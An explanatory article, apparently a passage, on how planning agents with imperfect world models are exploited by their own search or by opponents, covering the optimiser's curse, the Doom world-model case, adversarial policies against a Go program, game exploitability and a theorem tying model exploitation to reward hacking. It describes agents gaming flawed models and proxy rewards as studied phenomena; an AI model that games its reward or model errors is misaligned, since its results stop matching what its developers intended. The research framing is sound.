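# How agents that plan with an imperfect world model can be exploited

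## What does it mean to exploit an agent through its world model?

A model-based agent has an internal world model that predicts what will happen next given the present situation and an action. The agent chooses the action whose predicted consequences score best. Game programs that look ahead before they move work this way, and so do some robots. A world model of anything complicated contains errors, and their average size is a poor guide to the harm they do, because the situations the agent meets depend on its own choices and on those of whoever it deals with. An agent is exploited through its world model when its own search or an opponent leads it to act where the model is wrong, and it does worse as a result.

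"Exploitable" has different meanings in reinforcement learning, game theory and decision theory, which has caused some confusion about how much being rational protects an agent.

### How a planning agent chooses

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about AI systems that surprised their makers, explains reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to collect a numerical reward) with the example of a home-cleaning robot that has to put away a mug. The same example can illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot stands, what it holds and where the sink is. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as stepping forward or letting go. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, such as +1 when the mug lands safely in the sink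 and −5 when it breaks. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The *world model*, also called a transition model, takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent adds them up with a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that comes t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value. The discounted sum is the *return*, and the *expected value* of a policy π is its average return, with each possible course of events weighted by its probability:

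J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives a simple example of weighting outcomes by their probability. A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3.

A model-based optimiser predicts the outcomes of each option, scores them, and takes the highest-scoring option. Suppose the robot is one step from the sink and γ is 0.9. It can walk over and set the mug down, which always works but delays the reward by a step, so this option is worth 0.9. Or it can throw the mug. According to its world model, a throw lands safely 99% of the time and breaks the mug otherwise, so throwing is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.94, and the robot throws. If the true chance of a safe landing is 80%, the throw was actually worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. The robot's arithmetic and its rule for choosing were both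 correct, so a more careful maximiser with the same world model would also have thrown the mug.

### Random and systematic error

Random errors follow no pattern, so the overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many cases. A systematic error recurs in the same kind of situation, so it doesn't average out over more situations of that kind. If such situations were rare in the model's training data, they form a *blind spot*.

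Suppose a buying agent pays for each item exactly what its model estimates the item is worth. The estimate is right for 99% of items. The other 1% have some feature F, perhaps a maker's stamp that happened to go with high prices in the training data, and for these the estimate is 10 too high. A seller who brings items at random costs the agent 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 per item on average. A seller who has noticed F brings only items that have it, and costs the agent 10 per item. Over a thousand sales, the agent loses about 100 to the random seller and 10,000 to the informed one, although the model is the same in both cases and only the selection of items differs.

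Now suppose the mistakes were random instead: every estimate is 10 too high or 10 too low with equal chance, and nothing about an item gives away which. The typical error per item is now a hundred times larger than before, yet the informed seller has nothing to go on and the agent breaks even on average. (This holds only if the seller has to commit before seeing the bid. A seller who could walk away from the low bids would profit from random errors too.)

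The figures of 0.10 and 10 are the agent's *average-case* and *worst-case* losses. Ordinary testing measures the average case because it samples typical situations. Someone who checks fifty random items has about a 60% chance of never seeing F. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to defeat a Go program far stronger than any human, and asked whether improving average-case performance also improves worst-case performance. In the buying example, retraining that halved the share of items the agent misjudges, from 1% to 0.5%, would halve the average loss but leave the worst case at 10.

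### Two routes to the error

The informed seller steers the agent to its mistake, but the agent can also make that mistake without an opponent. Suppose it chooses instead from a catalogue of a thousand items with fixed prices, each priced at its true worth except for one bargain priced 5 below. The agent buys the item whose estimated value exceeds its price by the most. About ten items have F, and the agent's estimate for each of them is 10 above the price, while its estimate for the bargain is only 5 above. So the agent buys an item with F, gains nothing, and misses the 5 it could have gained from the bargain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) also distinguishes trouble caused by adversaries from trouble caused by the optimiser itself. It uses the term "model exploitation" for cases where, roughly, the model ranks one policy above another that is in fact better.

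Ha and Schmidhuber describe an unaided case in *World Models* (2018). In their scenario from the video game Doom, the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. They trained neural networks on 10,000 episodes of random play to predict what the player would see next and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside those predictions. In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting, and it could also move to extinguish fireballs as they formed. Neither works in the real game. When the predictions had almost no randomness, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, slightly fewer than the 210 of a policy that moves at random.

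At that setting the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so the model was wrong nearly everywhere and any policy would have scored well in it. The gap therefore doesn't quite show search finding a rare mistake. The vanishing fireballs are a better example, because the controller had to learn particular movements that worked only in the model. Dharna and colleagues retell the case and say that a model's blind spots become laws of physics for an agent that trains inside it.

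To exploit errors in its model, an agent's own search needs only a large enough set of options, including one that the model scores too high. An opponent has to find an error, deliberately or by chance, and must also be able to bring about a situation where it matters, for example by controlling which goods come to market or which positions arise on a board. But an opponent can hurt even an agent that hardly searches, such as the buying agent facing a seller, which doesn't compare options. An opponent can also use errors in both directions. If the agent sold goods at its own estimates as well as buying them, a trader could sell it what it overvalued and buy what it undervalued.

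### Exploitability in a zero-sum game

Game theory has an exact measure of how much an opponent could take. In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, and if both play as well as possible the first player receives on average a fixed amount, the *value* of the game, v\*. The *best response* to a policy x is the opposing policy that leaves x with the least. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define the exploitability of x as the difference between the value of the game and the worst payoff x can get:

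exploitability(x) = v\* − min over y of u(x, y)

Here u(x, y) is the expected payoff to x when the opponent plays y. Since the game is zero-sum, a best-responding opponent gains the same amount beyond its own share of the value.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the value of the game is 0. A player might play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

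| Opponent always plays | Player's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Rock | ½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0 |
| Paper | ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = −¼ |
| Scissors | ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 = ¼ |

An opponent who mixes the three moves gets an average of these results, so no mix does better for the opponent than always playing paper. The player's exploitability is 0 − (−¼) = ¼ per game. Playing each move a third of the time would reduce it to 0, and always playing rock would raise it to 1.

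Against an opponent who picks moves at random, though, the rock-heavy player averages 0, the same as a perfect player, so no number of such games would expose the habit. The best response to the rock-heavy player is to play paper every time. That policy would lose every game to an opponent who always plays scissors, so beating one particular player requires no general skill at the game.

Exploitability is a property of the policy, not of the world model behind it, though a wrong model can lead to an exploitable policy. For example, a player whose model predicts too many scissors will favour rock. The same formula applies to the buying agent if we count its overpayment as the seller's gain. A buyer with correct prices breaks even, while this agent loses 10 per item to the worst seller, so its exploitability is 10.

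Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for large games, because finding a best response requires going through the whole tree of possible play, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. Researchers instead train an opponent against the agent, and whatever that opponent wins beyond the value of the game is a lower bound on exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) presents one such method and tests it on games small enough for the exact answer, including Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. After 100,000 episodes of training, the paper's learning agent lost 0.72 per game to an opponent trained with an algorithm that approaches optimal play. A best response would have won about 2.39 per game from the agent, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than the 2.37 it would have won from a player who acts at random. The agent therefore looked mediocre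 from the match result alone, although in the worst case it was no better than an untrained player.

Timbers and colleagues point out a weakness in this measure. A strong chess program with one losing line that an opponent can force is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since both lose every game to a best response. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the flaw.

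### Why consistent preferences are no protection

Decision theorists use "exploitable" in a narrower sense, and readers can easily overestimate how much safety their results imply. Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a job candidate in 1955 who is offered three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in pay is large enough to matter. Holding A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same swaps.

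The cycle in the candidate's preferences makes this possible. Gustafsson adds that an argument of this kind is convincing only if the exploiter knows nothing the agent doesn't, since losing to someone better informed isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. This condition excludes the seller who knows about F.

Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is worth little to an agent, because it can be exploited in other ways. Fraudsters supply false information, and investors profit from understanding the market better than the people they trade with, and both can succeed against people whose preferences aren't cyclic. This is one of his reasons for rejecting the view, which some writers have argued for, that advanced AI systems will come to satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) because money pumps would ruin them if they didn't. An agent whose preferences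 satisfy these axioms behaves as if it maximised expected value. Bales adds that effort spent making an AI system's preferences consistent could instead have gone into making it better at reasoning about finance, which might protect it more.

The buying agent shows how different the two problems are. It always prefers more money to less, puts one price on each item, and would sell an item with F back for what it paid, so no series of trades can return it to where it started with less money. The job candidate can see that they paid $60 to end up where they began. The buying agent counts every purchase as an even exchange, so it sees no loss until it learns what the items are really worth.

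Probabilities raise the same issue. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss however the world turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a bookmaker can construct one against anybody whose betting odds violate the axioms of probability. A converse theorem from 1955 establishes, with some restrictions on the bets, that nobody can do so against odds that obey the axioms. But an agent whose odds obey the axioms can still lose reliably if its world model is wrong. Suppose an agent gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each for a coin that has tails on both sides. Somebody who has looked at the coin sells the agent tickets at 0.50 that pay 1 on heads, and the agent loses 0.50 on every toss. This isn't a Dutch book, because the agent would have made money if the coin had landed heads.

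The agent might learn that its model is wrong, but only if it gave the truth some chance to begin with. If it had given a 1% chance to the coin being two-tailed, and the rest to its being fair, ten tails in a row would raise that 1% to about 91%. If it had given the possibility no chance, no run of tails would change its belief. A buying agent whose model cannot represent F is in much the same position, even if it discovers after each sale what the item was worth. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves a version of this for whole markets. When traders can insure against every contingency, only their discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. Other things being equal, the market selects for traders who learn by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs did not exclude the truth. This selection can fail when some of that insurance is missing.

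## Why does planning seek out a model's errors?

The buying agent misjudges only 1% of items, but when it chose freely from a catalogue of a thousand, it bought one of the misjudged items. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because the estimate is wrong, so an agent that picks the highest estimate systematically favors overestimated options as well as good ones.

### The optimiser's curse

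Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyzed this problem for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value and recommend the top one. Their simplest example has three options, all truly worth 0. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If an analyst picks an option before estimating its value, the estimate will be right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

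The bias grows with the number of options. The highest estimate averages 1.54 among 10 options, 2.51 among 100 and 3.24 among 1,000. Each individual estimate is unbiased, so the bias comes entirely from taking the maximum.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more, because a small error then seldom changes which option ranks first. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original paper's figures because of a mistake in the simulation, but the corrected results still show less disappointment when the true values are further apart.

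Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value. The analyst writes down a prior (how the true values are likely to be spread before anyone estimates them) and a distribution for the errors, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. If both are normal, with prior mean μ, prior variance τ² and error variance σ², the result is

corrected estimate = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − μ)

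This correction moves every estimate towards the prior mean, by a larger fraction when the estimate is noisier. With μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, it halves each estimate. Among 100 such options, the highest raw estimate averages 3.55, while the option with that estimate is worth 1.77 on average. Halving the estimate removes this gap, so the chosen option is, on average, worth what the corrected estimate predicts.

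The analyst still picks the same option, though, because halving every estimate keeps their order. The correction changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, an estimate of 4 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5, so the analyst picks the second option.

The correction depends on having the right prior and error distribution. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 but the analyst assumes 1, the top corrected estimate among 100 options averages 2.80, while that option's true value averages 1.12. A wrong prior can also cause overestimation. If the options are all worth exactly 0 and the analyst halves the estimates anyway, the top one is still 1.25 too high on average. The analyst needs cases where the true value is known to detect these mistakes, because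 estimates with variance 2 are equally consistent with true values and errors of variance 1 each, and with identical options whose errors have variance 2.

### One overrated region

So far the errors have been independent across options, but a learned world model usually makes similar errors in similar situations. Suppose every option is still truly worth 0, but one in a thousand belongs to a region that the model overrates by 5, on top of the random error.

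| Options searched | Winner's average estimate with random errors only | Chance that the winner is from the overrated region |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | over 99.9% |

An option from this overrated region nearly always wins if the search includes it, beating 999 ordinary options about 95% of the time. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the search reaches the region, which is more likely in a wider search. Widening the search from 100 options to 10,000 adds only about 1.3 to the winner's estimate through random error, but it takes the planner from occasionally choosing an option in the overrated region to almost always choosing one.

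Averaging, the usual remedy for noise, makes the problem slightly worse here. If the agent evaluates each option 100 times with fresh random errors and takes the mean, the standard deviation falls to 0.1, and the best of 1,000 ordinary options looks worth only 0.32. The options in the region still look worth about 5, so ordinary options no longer beat them. The chance that the agent picks an option from the region rises from 61% to 63%, which is the chance that the search includes one.

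Shrinking every estimate by the same factor doesn't help either, since the region still has the highest estimate. The Bayesian correction would work if the agent's error distribution had greater uncertainty for that region, but then the agent would already know where its model was likely to be wrong.

Every option in this example is worth 0, so the agent's choice is worth less than it expected but no less than the alternatives. If one option were really worth 4, an agent that still picked from the overrated region would get 4 less than it could have.

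### The Doom experiment

The classic case is the Doom controller in *World Models*, which did worse than random play in the real game after training in a simulation with almost no randomness. Ha and Schmidhuber also tried four higher levels of randomness in the simulation.

Their model compresses each frame into 64 numbers and predicts the next 64 as a mixture of several normal distributions. Different components of the mixture can stand for different events, such as a monster firing or not firing. At each step the simulation draws the next frame from the mixture. A *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. The simulation sticks to the most likely continuation at low temperatures and produces less likely ones more often as the temperature rises. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each temperature and then ran it 100 times in the real game.

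| Temperature | Average steps survived in the simulation | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The level counts as solved at 750 steps. At a temperature of 0.50 the controller failed in the same way as at 0.10, but at 1.15 it did better in the real game than in the simulation. The real game was easier because simulated fireballs moved more erratically than real ones, and the controller sometimes died in the simulation for no visible reason. At 1.30 the simulation was so hard that the controller learned less from it.

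Randomness probably helped in two ways. Raising the temperature let the simulation jump to the component in which a monster fires, which brought back the missing fireballs. It also made precise tricks unreliable. Moving in a way that extinguishes a fireball works only if the model responds in one particular way, whereas dodging works under many variations. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the temperature changes both.

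It also took the real game to find the good setting. Judged by simulated scores alone, 0.10 looks best.

Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that policies that exploit a world model usually do so by visiting states far from its training data, where the model is wrong. Their model was trained only on random play, which includes little of what a purposeful player would do.

### Where the errors are

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied the link between data and errors on a much larger scale. They assembled MMBench2, which has 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, with the action recorded at every step. The tasks include robot arms, walking figures, mazes and Atari games. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of these tasks to predict future frames from past frames and actions.

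A "hallucination" here is a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what the simulator does. The error can begin before the model predicts anything. Given a maze that wasn't in its training data, the model may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a different maze. In other cases, the predicted future hardly depends on the action, so a planner can't use it to choose between actions. The prediction can also drift into impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

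All three were most common where the training data were thin, especially at the edges of the region that the recorded behaviour had visited. Hansen and Wang devised three warning signals that need only the model. One measures how much a prediction changes when the model repeats it with different random seeds. Over 9,000 held-out clips, each signal correlated with the actual error at a strength of about 0.80. The number of training frames from a task was barely better than chance at flagging bad predictions, which suggests that where the data lie matters more than how much there is.

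A test on the ten tasks left out of training supports the same conclusion. With no new data, a planner using the model scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the model further on 50 recordings per task from expert policies raised the score to 0.362, and recordings of human play worked equally well. Recordings of random actions made the predicted videos far more accurate, yet the planner's score fell to 0.228. These scores average only three episodes per task, so the drop may be noise, but better predictions clearly didn't lead to better plans. Random actions rarely reach the states a good plan needs to pass through. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots.

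### When a longer search makes worse plans

Bad labels, as well as thin data, can cause systematic error, and the best recent measurement of exploitation traces one severe case to them. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on three publicly released *latent* world models, which predict compressed features of an image rather than the image itself. The planner looks for actions whose predicted end point is closest to a goal image. Its usual search procedure, the *cross-entropy method*, draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 that score best in the model, draws the next 300 near those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

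Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it worked. On a task called Wall, in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, 56% of the plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling.

They also measured how much of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. The figure was about 85% at round 10 but only 44% by round 20, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on model error. This is the optimiser's curse again. Early candidates really differ, and the model's predictions are accurate enough to separate good plans from bad ones. Later candidates all look good, so the choice between them depends mostly on the model's errors.

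The cause was a mismatch in the training data for Wall. The video showed the agent moving two units per unit of action, while the recorded positions showed one. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action changes the position, but its error on held-out data was still normal. The search found plans with oversized actions that exploited this underestimate. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the same 30-round search succeeded 82% of the time, so a long search isn't harmful in itself.

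Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the share of problems that a planner solved at some round but then failed with its final plan ranged from 0% to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six. For DINO-WM, the model family that did badly on Wall, it was 0% on two other tasks with the same planner.

Restricting the planner to familiar actions only partly helped. On Wall, limiting each action to the range of the training data cut the loss from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, the loss stayed at 16% because nearly all the actions were already within that range, and the model mispredicted the sequence even though each action was ordinary.

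Tian and colleagues also could not pick out the bad plans in advance. They tried the predicted cost, the distance from the training data and several other novelty scores, but none got above 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hansen and Wang did succeed with warning signals, but they used different signals and tested them on recorded behaviour. A planner, by contrast, makes its final choice through thousands of comparisons that favour plans predicted to reach the goal. These comparisons eliminate most plans with visibly strange predictions, so the errors that remain are hard to detect.

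### Why prediction scores can miss the problem

Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error, but a planner needs the model to rank the options correctly. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the model predicts 11, 12 and 13, every prediction is off by 10, but the planner still picks the best option. If it predicts 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, the planner picks the worst option, even though no prediction is off by more than 1.1.

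Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, looked for this in real models. They compared the predicted and actual outcomes of 300 action sequences from the same starting state, and split the error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that affects the differences between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the error in the differences ranked the sequences better than correcting only the common error, even though it left more total error. In a separate test on another model, however, correcting the common error worked better on two tasks. In an extreme case, removing one safeguard from that model's training cut its prediction error by four orders of magnitude but made planning worse on every task. The model's representation of the world had collapsed into something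 trivially easy to predict.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of *LeWorldModel*, a system that several of these studies use, on a two-room navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst of the three for distant goals, so that error would have been a poor basis for choosing a version for those goals.

Plans can also fail for reasons other than exploitation. A planner using LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes the gap to how the planner scores plans, not to the model's predictions. Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* reports a similar result on a navigation task with a deceptive layout. The best planner that scored plans with a single number succeeded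 26.5% of the time, while planners that steered by waypoints succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time.

Planning can also fail because of poor search. In *IMWM* (2026), replacing the learned predictions with the true dynamics hardly improved a planner with a limited budget, and made it worse on one task. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts a failure as a search error if another planner with the same model, scoring rule and budget would have avoided it. Because search can cause failures, a low success rate is weak evidence of exploitation. A clearer sign is the pattern on Wall, where the predicted result keeps improving as the real one gets worse.

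### What separates mild cases from severe ones

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found little sign of exploitation. Their planner starts from actions proposed by a trained policy, improves them by following the slope of the predicted return, carries out only the first action and then plans again. On a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, predicted and actual returns stayed close. They conclude that the planner probably wasn't exploiting the model, and credit the short prediction horizon (15 steps in this version) and the constant replanning.

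Another possible explanation is that the planner barely searched. It considered five action sequences and adjusted each one once, which took 75 evaluations of the model per decision, compared with 120,000 for two older planners in the same comparison. Spieler and Behnke suggest that a planner that stays close to its trained policy is less likely to enter states unfamiliar to the model. They checked for exploitation on one task with three training runs, and say that models of other tasks may be less accurate. On some tasks, looking further ahead or optimising for longer made performance worse.

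The kind of search matters too. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested two planners on the same model of a maze. One followed the model's gradient for many steps, and the gap between its predicted and true distance from the goal kept growing. The other used the cross-entropy method and had practically no gap. Tian and colleagues later found no lost problems for the cross-entropy method on the same maze task. But that method did badly on the Wall task, and Dream-MPC follows gradients without much trouble, so neither kind of search is safe or unsafe on its own. In the severe cases, the model has a systematic error within the planner's reach, and the planner optimises enough to find it.

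Replanning limits the damage because the agent starts again from where it really is. In the standard protocol for Wall, the planner stops after 10 rounds, just before its plans start to deteriorate, and plans again if the first attempt fails. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second raised that to 88%. On Cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%. Replanning can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a mug. It also doesn't correct the model, so the buying agent would still buy items with F even if it reconsidered before every purchase.

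The prediction horizon matters because errors accumulate. If each predicted step has a 2% chance of going wrong, a prediction is right 94% of the time after 3 steps, 74% after 15 steps, and only 13% after 100 steps. But short horizons limit which goals a planner can reach. According to *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a world model can guide planning only when the target lies close to the end of the imagined trajectory. A planner that looks 15 steps ahead may avoid many of its model's errors but fail to find a way to reach a goal 100 steps away. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a horizon within which a planner can keep exploitation within a chosen tolerance.

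## How accurate must a model be before it is safe to plan with?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation in terms of how a model ranks policies, because a planner relies on its model to rank them correctly. A flawed model can almost never avoid exploitation if every misranking counts, but when only large misrankings count, Bhamidipaty and colleagues can calculate how far ahead an agent can safely plan with a model of a given accuracy.

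### When a model gets the order wrong

Take a task with fixed states, actions, rewards and discount factor, and two transition models: T, which describes the real world, and T′, which the agent plans with. Write J_T(π) for the expected value of policy π under T. The two models are *exploitable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

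In other words, π is really better, but π′ looks better in the agent's model. For the robot with the mug, carrying is really better but throwing scores higher in its model, so the two are an *inverted pair*. ("Exploitable" here describes two models of one task, whereas exploitability in a game describes a policy facing its worst opponent.)

Two special cases never produce an inverted pair. A model is *trivial* if every policy in the set has the same value under it, for example because actions make no difference to what happens. Such a model never ranks one policy above another, so it cannot rank a pair in the wrong order. Two models are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order, ties included.

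Two models can be equivalent, meaning that they rank policies in the same order, even if their transition probabilities differ. In one example from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, an agent moves among three states and earns a reward in only one. They blended the true transition probabilities 70:30 with uniform ones, which made every probability wrong. But they compared only policies that choose between two actions with the same probabilities in every state. Raising the probability of one of the actions improved the policy under both models, so both ranked the policies in the same order.

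### Why nearly every error inverts some pair

The order is rarely preserved when the set of policies is richer. The argument is simplest when the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of two policies from then on. For this case, Bhamidipaty and colleagues adapt a proof from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022).

Suppose the coin chooses between the best policy and the worst. (If no policy is best in both reality and the model, the best policy in each already form an inverted pair, and the same holds for the worst.) Every other policy is worth as much as the coin at some weighting. Suppose one policy is worth a 40% chance of the best policy in reality, but a 60% chance in the model. A fair coin toss then beats this policy in reality and loses to it in the model, so the two are an inverted pair. To avoid this, the model would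 have to match every policy to the same weighting as in reality, which would make the model equivalent to reality.

Most learned policies are stationary, meaning that they choose actions from the current state alone and can't remember a coin toss. Mixing the action probabilities of two such policies is therefore different from tossing a coin once to decide which one to follow. In a corridor, someone who tosses once walks steadily to one end, while someone who tosses at every step wanders back and forth. As a result, the value of a stationary policy doesn't change linearly with its action probabilities, and the proof has to use slopes.

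A stationary policy is a list of probabilities, so we can picture it as a point on a map, with its value as the height of the ground there. The *gradient* at a point is the direction in which the ground rises fastest. A small step leads uphill if it is less than 90 degrees from the gradient, and downhill if it is more than 90 degrees from it. The real world and the model give two different landscapes over the same map. If their gradients at some point are nonzero and point in different directions, some small step leads uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other. That step and the opposite step lead to two policies that form an inverted pair.

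Even a slight error in the model can make it predict that a change to the policy will lower the return when the change would actually raise it. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, p and q. In reality, raising p by 0.01 adds 0.030 to the return, and raising q by 0.01 adds 0.010. The model has the correct figure for p but puts the figure for q at 0.011. If p is raised by 0.01 and q is lowered by 0.029, the real return goes up by 0.030 − 0.029 = 0.001, but the predicted return goes down by 0.0319 − 0.030 = 0.0019.

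The only way to avoid this is for the two gradients to point the same way wherever neither is zero. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that if this holds throughout a small region of policies, it holds everywhere, because the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities. The two models then rank all policies in the same order, which makes them equivalent.

It follows that if a set of policies contains an *open set*, a region in which all the probabilities can vary a little independently, then any two transition models that are neither trivial nor equivalent on that set are exploitable. This theorem does not apply to the three-state example, because varying its single adjustable number traces only a line through the space of policies.

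Considering only sensible policies does not avoid the problem. The theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose value is within some margin of the best, however small the margin, because that set contains an open region. For the same reason, it applies to the set of all nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one action at least 99% of the time in every state.

The result for near-optimal policies is less alarming if the margin is measured in real value. When the model ranks two such policies in the wrong order, choosing the worse one loses at most the margin, because both are within it. If the margin is instead measured in the model's value, the theorem doesn't limit the loss, because a policy that is nearly optimal in the model may be terrible in practice.

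### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent optimises an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and, as a result, scores badly on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues formalised this risk four years earlier with the same definition, except that they compare two reward functions in one environment. They call the pair "hackable" if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders.

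"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is really worth twice as much.

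Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions are hackable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless they are trivial or equivalent. Their proof relies on value being linear in the reward, but value isn't linear in the transition probabilities. The gradient argument doesn't depend on why two value functions differ, so it applies whether the difference comes from the reward or the transition probabilities.

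Every case of model exploitation can also be recast as reward hacking. If a model ranks two policies in the wrong order, we can keep the true transition model and define a new reward for each combination of state and action, based on how much more often the worse policy visits it than the better policy does. An agent with this reward and accurate beliefs would also prefer the worse policy. The new reward is only guaranteed to reproduce the model's mistake about these two policies, and may rank other policies differently than the model does.

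The reverse doesn't always work. Suppose the true reward is given for pressing a green button and the proxy reward for pressing a red one, wherever the agent is. No false belief about what happens next could lead an agent with the true reward to press red, because the consequences of a press don't affect the reward.

The theories also differ for finite lists of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for almost any such list, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the reward until two policies tie, and stops before their order reverses. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the proof needs an extra condition, which excludes lists of policies whose patterns of visits all fall on one line.

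Bhamidipaty and colleagues show by counterexample that transition models have no matching guarantee. In their two-state task, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and a third earns the full reward in only one of the states. These policies rank in the same order whatever the transition probabilities are. A planner choosing among them is therefore safe with any flawed transition model, but no model ranks them differently from the true one. Nobody has yet found general conditions that determine when a finite list of policies has a safe model that ranks them differently.

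### The safe horizon

Many inversions are too small to matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a tolerance, ε. The real environment and the agent's model of it are *ε-exploitable* if some policy is better than another by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε in the model.

The model's error, δ, is the largest *total variation distance* between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state, over all combinations of state and action. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The model predicts a 99% chance that the mug lands safely when thrown, but the true chance is 80%, so the distance is 0.19. The robot's δ is therefore at least 0.19, however well its model predicts everything else.

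The last quantity needed is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. It equals the discounted return from earning a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is the largest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The *safe horizon* H is the longest effective horizon at which a given δ rules out inversions larger than ε. It is the larger solution of

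(H − 1)(H − ε) = ε/δ

Let B be the largest error in the model's estimate of any policy's value. In an inversion of more than ε on both sides, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. No such inversion can exist if B is at most ε.

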